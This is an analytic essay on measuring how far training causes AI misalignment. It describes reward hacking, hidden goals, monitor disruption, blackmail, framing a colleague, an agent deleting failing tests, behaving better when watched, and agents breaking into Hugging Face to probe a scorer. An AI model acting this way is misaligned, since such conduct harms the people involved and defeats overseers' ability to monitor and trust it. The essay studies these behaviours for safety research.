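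This control also separates the training conditions less clearly than it first appeared to. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dickson in which models trained on requested insecure code were significantly more misaligned than the original models, but less misaligned than models trained on unrequested insecure code. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, the judged rates of misalignment did not consistently differ between the two kinds of training.

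A model can rarely give misaligned answers to standard questions but give them more often on other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models trained first on insecure code and then on ordinary helpful and harmless answers. The second round made misaligned answers much rarer, but when a coding instruction preceded the questions, the rate was ten times higher, at 0.41%. A control that gives few misaligned answers to everyday questions should therefore also be tested on prompts that resemble its training data. Otherwise the estimate of p0 may be too low and the risk ratio too high.

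### Which models show the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. They collected 720 sentence completions per model and had another model score them from 0 to 10. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, scored significantly worse after training on insecure code than on secure code with both seeds. Both were among the largest models tested. Three more showed the effect with one seed. GPT-OSS-20B scored about one point better on average after training on insecure code than on secure code.

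These are differences in average scores, so they can't be converted to a FAR, but they do suggest that model size matters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* fits this pattern. It found that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four model families tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters). When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, and the effect correlated even more strongly with model size than it did for insecure code (0.90, compared with 0.67). However, some of the test questions were also about safety and harm, so part of the change may simply reflect what the models had been taught.

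A small effect can still have a large risk ratio. In Dickson's study, the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers well under 1% of the time, but this was about ten times the original models' rate, which gives a risk ratio of about 10 and a FAR of 0.9. Most tests of a few hundred answers would find few or no misaligned ones.

The same training data can also give a risk ratio near 1 or a much larger one, depending on when training stops. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of its 40 training steps, but was not yet significantly more misaligned than its secure counterpart. By the end of training, the gap was about three points out of ten.

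### Reward hacking and its reframing

Developers wouldn't fine-tune a product on 6,000 security flaws by accident, so *reward hacking* is a more natural source of misbehavior. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If a coding task awards points for passing tests, the model may learn to earn them by ending the program before the tests run.

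In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned reward hacking in the company's own training environments became misaligned more broadly. For example, it sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. They taught the model about the hacks either by describing them in the prompt or by first training it on invented documents about them. They also tried *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model still hacked, but the wider misalignment largely disappeared.

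*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the main comparisons with Llama 3.3 70B. It used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. Its misalignment score, from 0 to 1, averages ten measures, including how often the model uses blackmail to stop a new monitoring system.

| Training condition | Runs | Misalignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking possible | 5 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
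| Hacking possible and described as acceptable | 5 | About the same as in runs that never learned to hack |
| Loopholes closed | 5 | Lower than with hacking |
| Documents approving of hacking, then hacking possible | 4 | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The runs with the loopholes closed are the matched control for hacking. Comparing runs where the model happened to learn hacking with runs where it didn't would be weaker, because whatever led a model to discover the hacks might also have made it misaligned. Closing the loopholes avoids this problem because the experimenters decide which runs have them.

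The runs with inoculation prompts test how much of the misalignment depends on how training presents the hacking. With these prompts, almost all of the increase in misalignment disappeared, as it did when the loopholes were closed. In this setting the misalignment required both the hacking and the lack of permission, so the attributable fractions for the two would overlap, like those for two emitters of greenhouse gases. The prompt may also change how quickly a model learns to hack, so this comparison may not isolate the effect of the framing.

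Training on documents that approved of hacking made the model more misaligned once it learned to hack, whereas a prompt that approved of hacking had the opposite effect. Misalignment rose even though the documents led the model to speak well of hacking, including when challenged. All four runs with the documents scored higher for misalignment than all five without them. Chance alone would produce this split with a probability of 1/126, or 0.008, since there are 126 ways to choose four runs from nine. Part of the gap predated reinforcement learning, because the documents had already made the model more willing to disrupt the monitoring system.

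### When two identical runs disagree

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models and found a less consistent effect. With the invented documents, only the Olmo models learned to hack. The table gives the misalignment rates for all four of those runs. In the colleague test, a trading assistant can fabricate evidence against a human colleague to get its role expanded.

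| Run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The two Olmo 7B runs differ only in their random seed, yet one frames a colleague 1.7 times as often as the other. If we mistook the seed for a cause, it would have a FAR of 0.4. The run with the lower framing rate disrupts a monitor 2.5 times as often as the other. Sampling more answers from the same two models would make the estimate of each difference more precise but would not remove the difference, so a reliable risk ratio needs many training runs in each condition. Most of the average effect in the first row also comes from framing a colleague, which contributes 10.8 of the 12.8 points.

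The choice of control changed the conclusion here as well. The documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so a comparison with the original model would overstate the effect of hacking. Golechha and colleagues therefore also ran the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled. Olmo 32B was still significantly more misaligned than this control. For Olmo 7B the increase was less clear, because the control had also become more misaligned.

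Golechha and colleagues found that a prompt asking the model to hack gave the highest average misalignment, which conflicts with Jose and Stastny's results for inoculation prompting. When a reader raised this, Golechha's team agreed that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. The replications support a causal effect of hacking on misalignment in some models, but they give no single ratio that would apply to others.

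### From training data to a goal

The experimenters decide which data each copy receives, so the cause is exogenous. With enough runs, the difference between the copies is an effect of the training, and FAR is at least a lower bound on the probability of necessity. If p0 is close to zero, a misaligned answer from the insecure model almost certainly would not have occurred without the fine-tuning.

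But the cause in that statement is a set of training examples. The risk ratio would be the same whether those examples gave the model a goal or made it imitate a kind of character who says cruel things. In the *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues write that they "purposefully refrain from claiming the models have misaligned goals". Their models behaved much the same whether they stood to gain or lose points, which we would not expect from a model pursuing points. Betley and colleagues think a "toxic persona" is a possible explanation, partly because other researchers have linked the misbehaviour to patterns inside the models.

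The colleague test looks more like pursuing a goal, since the assistant gains influence by framing someone. To test this, researchers could add a version in which the assistant gains nothing by framing the colleague, and run both the hacking model and its control in both versions. If hacking had taught the model to seek influence, the gap between the two models should shrink when there is no influence to gain. If the gap stayed the same, a general readiness to do harm would be the better explanation.

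### Are the experiments too contrived?

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI *scheming*, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers were excited by anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herbert Terrace later analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think studies of scheming similarly rely on striking examples, use too few control conditions, and lack a clear theory of what would count as evidence. They argue that the seriousness of the risk is a reason for better methods.

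The experiments with insecure code and reward hacking do well by this standard, because they count failures and include matched controls. Their training is easier to criticize as unrealistic. A referee for the *Nature* article objected that practitioners would be unlikely to train a product on insecure code, and that in practice only a small fraction of the examples would be unsafe. Betley and colleagues replied that narrow fine-tuning is common and that training on harmful advice in many other fields has the same effect. But their article also cites evidence that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, so this kind of data is unlikely to cause it by accident.

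Golechha and colleagues accept that a good model organism should arise in a way that could plausibly happen in ordinary training. They consider reward hacking a good candidate because documents about it could easily enter a model's training data. MacDiarmid and colleagues used real production environments, which also answers much of the complaint. The replications are further from ordinary practice. Golechha and colleagues trained their models on about 70,000 documents about the hacks, with no other text mixed in, while Jose and Stastny described the hacks in the prompt and set problems with faulty tests. Such choices may affect what researchers conclude about a model's inner workings as well as its failure rate. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites research by Szablewski and colleagues, which found that these conclusions depend strongly and unpredictably on how the model organism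 was trained.

Even a realistic experiment leaves open how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way. Suppose that one deployed model in 1,000 has had the harmful training, and that such models give misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the rest. If every model is used equally, a million answers would include:

- 1,000 answers from the affected models, of which 200 are misaligned
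- 999,000 answers from the other models, of which 999 are misaligned

The risk ratio is 200 and the FAR is 0.995 for the affected models, but the harmful training accounts for only 199 of the 1,199 misaligned answers across all models, or 17%. Epidemiologists call this share the *population attributable fraction*. A developer who finds the harmful examples in a model's training data can apply the FAR of 0.995 to that model's failures, if the experiment matches its training closely enough. For a misaligned answer from a model whose training history is unknown, the figure is 17%, and it would fall to about 2% if only one model in 10,000 had received the harmful training.

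## Removing a suspected goal: which intervention defines the counterfactual

To attribute a failure to a learned goal instead of a set of training examples, developers have to specify what the same model would be like without the goal. This is easiest when someone gave the model the goal on purpose.

### A goal planted on purpose

Marks and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a language model to test whether auditors could find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these are habits, such as flattery, while others are closer to goals, such as a secret loyalty in world politics.

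The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had seen the behaviour in a fictitious model called PRISM-4. A prompt then told each model that it was PRISM-4. Many models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them not to admit it.

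An automated auditor questioned each target model and submitted ten guesses about what it was hiding. With an ordinary chat interface, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. From that baseline, the rate rose to 58.0% when a second model wrote varied passages for the target to continue, and fell to 22.3% when the auditor also saw answers from a version of the target steered towards honesty. An auditor who did not know the answer would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was right before anyone could remove the goal.

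Sheshadri and colleagues used the original Llama as their baseline, and every trained model showed its behaviour more strongly than the baseline did. But the original lacks everything the team added, including the ordinary conversations and the training against confession. A closer match would be a copy given the same training, except with ordinary conversations in place of every example of the behaviour. Developers who know how a goal was planted know which examples to leave out, but they still have to choose what to replace them with.

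### When nobody planted the goal

If a goal arose by accident, developers have no list of examples to leave out. They could retrain the model without the data they suspect, train the finished model further against the goal, or suppress an internal pattern they associate with it.

Suppose the agent from the first section deletes failing tests in 2% of runs, so p1 is 0.02. The three removals might give these invented results:

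| Removal | p0 | Risk ratio | FAR | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training against the goal | 0.015 | 1.3 | 0.25 | The agent behaves better in situations like those in the new training, but keeps the goal |
| Retraining without the suspected data | 0.004 | 5 | 0.80 | The goal never forms, and only accidental deletions remain |
| Suppressing an internal pattern | 0.001 | 20 | 0.95 | The agent loses the goal and also becomes more careful with files |

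All three values of p0 could be exactly right. They differ because "the same model without the goal" could mean any of three models.

The philosophers Spirtes and Scheines call this problem an *ambiguous manipulation*. Their example is total cholesterol, which includes LDL and HDL. High LDL raises the risk of heart disease, while high HDL is associated with a lower risk. We cannot say how a patient's risk would change if their total were 30 points lower until we know which kind would fall. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman raised the same objection to estimates of how many deaths obesity causes. People can lose weight by exercising, dieting or taking up smoking, and the effect on their life expectancy depends on which they choose.

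For cholesterol, the solution is to measure LDL and HDL separately. Nobody can yet list the components of a learned goal, so anyone reporting a FAR for a goal should specify how the goal was removed, as in "0.80 relative to retraining without these data".

### Changing the training

Most measurements of such removals come from studies of emergent misalignment, where researchers know which training data caused the misalignment. They remove a broad tendency to give harmful answers, which may not be a goal, but choosing the counterfactual is just as hard.

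In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health and car maintenance. All these models became misaligned, but replacing the harmful data with correct answers prevented the misalignment.

Further training also removed nearly all of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues gave the model trained on insecure code 35 short training steps on correct answers, and misalignment fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with good health advice. The model retrained on secure code was less likely to go on writing insecure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that the health advice mainly stopped the misalignment from spreading, while the secure code did more to undo what the model had first learned. The choice of removal would hardly change the FAR for harmful answers, but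 it might change the FAR for insecure code.

A model can also stop failing while part of the cause remains. When only 5% of the training examples were harmful, an internal pattern linked to misalignment became more active, but the model still gave no misaligned answers in the tests. A p0 of zero after removing most of the suspected data would therefore not show that the whole cause was gone.

It is also unclear how far back in training the suspected data go. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origins of such patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. "Retraining without the suspected data" could therefore mean leaving out a few thousand fine-tuning examples or removing such stories from the pretraining text. Removing the stories would probably also change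 what the model knows about fiction and history.

### Suppressing a pattern inside the model

A *direction* is a particular combination of the numbers in a model's activations. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a direction while the model runs, which is called *steering*. To find directions worth testing, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations into many simpler patterns.

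Wang and colleagues started with 2.1 million patterns of internal activity, took 1,000 that had become more active after harmful training, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment when strengthened in the original GPT-4o. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models that had received the harmful training. Vetter and colleagues obtained similar results in four open models, where steering a single pattern brought misalignment close to its original rate.

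Even with the same pattern, the result can depend on when and where researchers remove it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used a small group of directions from a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model read identical text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The directions came from the difference in its activations, before any harmful training. Three removals gave these results:

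| Removal | Effect on misaligned answers | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| From the activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% to 0.0% | 1 |
| From the activations of the finished model as it answers | Reduced by 36% | 0.36 |
| From the weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.7% to 26.6% | about 0 |

Removing a random group of directions throughout fine-tuning left the rate at 27.5%, so the first result depended on which directions the experiment removed. The third experiment trained fewer parts of the model than the first, so the removal isn't the only difference between them. All three results come from one model in a preprint by a single author. Still, the FARs range from 0 to 1, a wider spread than in the invented example.

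The preprint also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a smaller model away from the harmful persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. That would give a FAR of −1.1. They think training may have compensated for the steering. Each condition had only one run, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Steering can also produce a model that differs from the original in other ways. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model whose misalignment rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Two methods of steering it towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%, giving FARs of 0.41 and 0.49. Although the steered models were still more misaligned than the original, they scored higher on a separate honesty test, at 79.4% and 74.6% compared with 56.3%.

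Restoring part of the original model is less likely to overshoot. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) replaced the contributions of five *attention heads*, components that carry information between tokens, with those from the model before its harmful training. This reduced misalignment more than matched random replacements did. The method requires a copy of the model from before it acquired the tendency, and developers may not have one if the goal formed gradually.

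### Suppressing a failure without removing its cause

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to the work on the toxic persona, reports that strengthening a different pattern was enough to bring misalignment below 1% in all the harmful models. Harmful training had weakened this pattern, which is associated with the model's normal role as an assistant. If weakening the toxic persona and strengthening the assistant persona can each prevent most of the failures, their attributable fractions overlap, as they do for joint causes of a heatwave.

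When researchers steered the original model, strengthening misaligned personas made it misaligned, but weakening many of the patterns that had restored good behaviour had only a limited effect. OpenAI therefore describes these patterns as protective. An intervention can stop a failure without removing its cause, just as aspirin relieves a headache that a lack of aspirin did not cause.

Developers can check for this by applying the same intervention to a model that never had the goal. Suppose the agent retrained without the suspected data never had it, and suppressing the pattern in that agent cuts deletions from 0.4% to 0.1%. The intervention then prevents accidental deletions as well as deliberate ones. The p0 of 0.001 in the invented table is therefore too low for judging the goal alone, and the retrained agent's p0 of 0.004 gives the more relevant FAR of 0.80.

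The opposite problem is a goal that survives the removal. The Qwen experiment edited the persona directions out of a finished model's weights, then measured how strongly it had to reintroduce them to bring the misalignment back. If the edit had worked, this should have taken a stronger push than before, but it took the same push as in the unedited model. When the experiment extracted the pattern again, about 97% of it was still present. A low failure rate after an edit is weak evidence that the goal is gone unless developers also try to bring it back.

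### Goals and skills learned together

Even after developers choose how to remove the goal, FAR equals the probability of necessity (PN) only if exogeneity and monotonicity hold. Unlike greenhouse gas levels in a climate model, a learned goal is not exogenous, because training produces it along with skills that also affect the failure.

For example, the versions of an agent that trained longest on coding tasks might have the strongest goal of passing tests and also be the best at finding and editing test files. If developers compared these versions with less trained ones that lack the goal, they would attribute some test deletions to the goal even though those deletions depended on the extra skill.

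Setting the goal from outside avoids this confounding, but only if the intervention leaves the skills unchanged. In the Qwen model, the removal that prevented all misalignment also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in its training data. That result is hard to interpret because both measurements used the same ratings of alignment. A second, clearer experiment prevented fine-tuning from changing a group of weight directions shared by several misaligned models. This restriction removed some of the misalignment, but it also removed a skill. The model's score for portraying a competent wrongdoer on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50, compared with 9.56 under a random restriction of the same kind.

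If removing the goal from the coding agent also made it worse at finding test files, p0 would be too low and the FAR would be too high. Developers should test the relevant skills before and after the removal. For this agent, they could ask both versions to delete a specified test file and check that they do it equally well.

### A model that behaves better when watched

Monotonicity does not hold if the goal sometimes prevents the failure. For example, a model that hides its goal might be especially careful when it expects people to check its work.

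Suppose developers run the agent 10,000 times, with people visibly reviewing half the runs:

| | Deletions in 5,000 watched runs | Deletions in 5,000 unwatched runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the goal | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Without the goal | 20 | 20 | 40 |

FAR is 1 − 40/200, or 0.8. Suppose the 20 accidental deletions in the unwatched runs would have happened with or without the goal. The goal then caused the other 180 of the 200 deletions, so PN is 0.9. FAR is lower because it subtracts the 20 accidents the goal prevented in the watched runs from the 180 deletions it caused.

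The bounds on PN used for the 2003 heatwave still hold if the removal is exogenous. Here they put PN between 0.8 and 1, so a deletion more likely than not depended on the goal. Analysing the unwatched runs separately gives the correct value, 1 − 20/200 = 0.9. If developers had tested only watched runs, they would have found no deletions with the goal present and might have concluded that the goal made the agent safer.

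Järviniemi and colleagues varied whether a scenario implied human review, so researchers can make this comparison in practice. The comparison works only if the model believes nobody is watching in the runs that don't imply review.

The bounds do not determine which removal to use. For the three removals in the invented table, PN is at least 0.25, 0.80 or 0.95, and at most 1 in each case. The deletion more likely than not depended on the goal if the counterfactual is retraining or suppression, but the evidence does not establish this if the counterfactual is further training.

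### Replaying the same random choices

For the 2003 heatwave, PN made sense only if the summer's weather stayed the same when the warming was removed. In a language model, the random numbers used to choose each token correspond to the weather. If we could replay them in a model without the goal, we might find out whether one particular deletion would still have happened.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to generate the response an altered model would have given under the same sampling randomness. The method adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. For an existing response, it draws a set of random numbers that would have led the original model to produce that response,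 then uses the same numbers in the altered model.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), by Chatzi and colleagues, gives an example in which a model picks A, which had a probability of 0.6, over B, which had 0.4. In an altered model, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. A fresh draw from the altered model would produce B 30% of the time, but a replay always produces A, because the change made A more likely relative to B.

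Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to compare original texts with replays after various interventions. Even narrowly targeted interventions had side effects. For example, changing how a model represented gender also altered unrelated text. Trying to remove one goal could likewise change unrelated behaviour.

The difficulty is that different sampling procedures can give the same probabilities but different replays. Suppose the agent has three options when its tests fail:

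| Option | Probability with the goal | Probability without the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the tests | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Fix the code | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Ask for help | 0.48 | 0.396 |

Software could draw one random number between 0 and 1 instead of adding Gumbel noise, and give each option its own stretch of that range. If "delete" comes first, the agent deletes the tests when the number is below 0.02 with the goal, and below 0.004 without it. Without the goal, one fifth of the original deletions would still happen, so PN is 0.8.

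If "fix" instead comes first and "delete" second, the agent with the goal deletes the tests when the number is between 0.50 and 0.52. Without the goal, it deletes them when the number is between 0.600 and 0.604. These ranges do not overlap, so none of the deletions that happen with the goal would happen without it, and PN is 1.

| How the random choices carry over | PN |
|---|---|
| Gumbel noise, reused | 0.80 |
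| One random number, reused, with "delete" first | 0.80 |
| One random number, reused, with "fix" first | 1 |
| New random numbers | 0.996 |

We could not determine which PN is correct by doing more runs, because p1 and p0 are the same in every row. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that two causal models can agree about the effect of every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. They chose Gumbel noise because it is simple and has a long history in models of human choice. Those are sensible reasons for a convention, but they are not evidence about what would have happened in one particular deletion.

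*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the convention always makes the observed token more likely in the replay. In the example, the probability of deleting the tests again is 20% with the reused noise and 0.4% with new random numbers.

If developers know exactly how their software sampled the tokens, they can replay that procedure. But PN could then depend on the order in which the software lists its options, which few people would consider relevant to whether the goal caused the deletion. A replay of thousands of tokens may also soon have little in common with the original, because the same random numbers apply to different text once the two responses differ. The range from 0.8 to 1 is a safer answer than any single replay, because it doesn't depend on the sampling procedure.

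### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answers. Calculating a FAR for a learned tendency to game scorers would require the probability of such an attack in the same evaluation with and without that tendency. But METR could not run the main model, and its investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.
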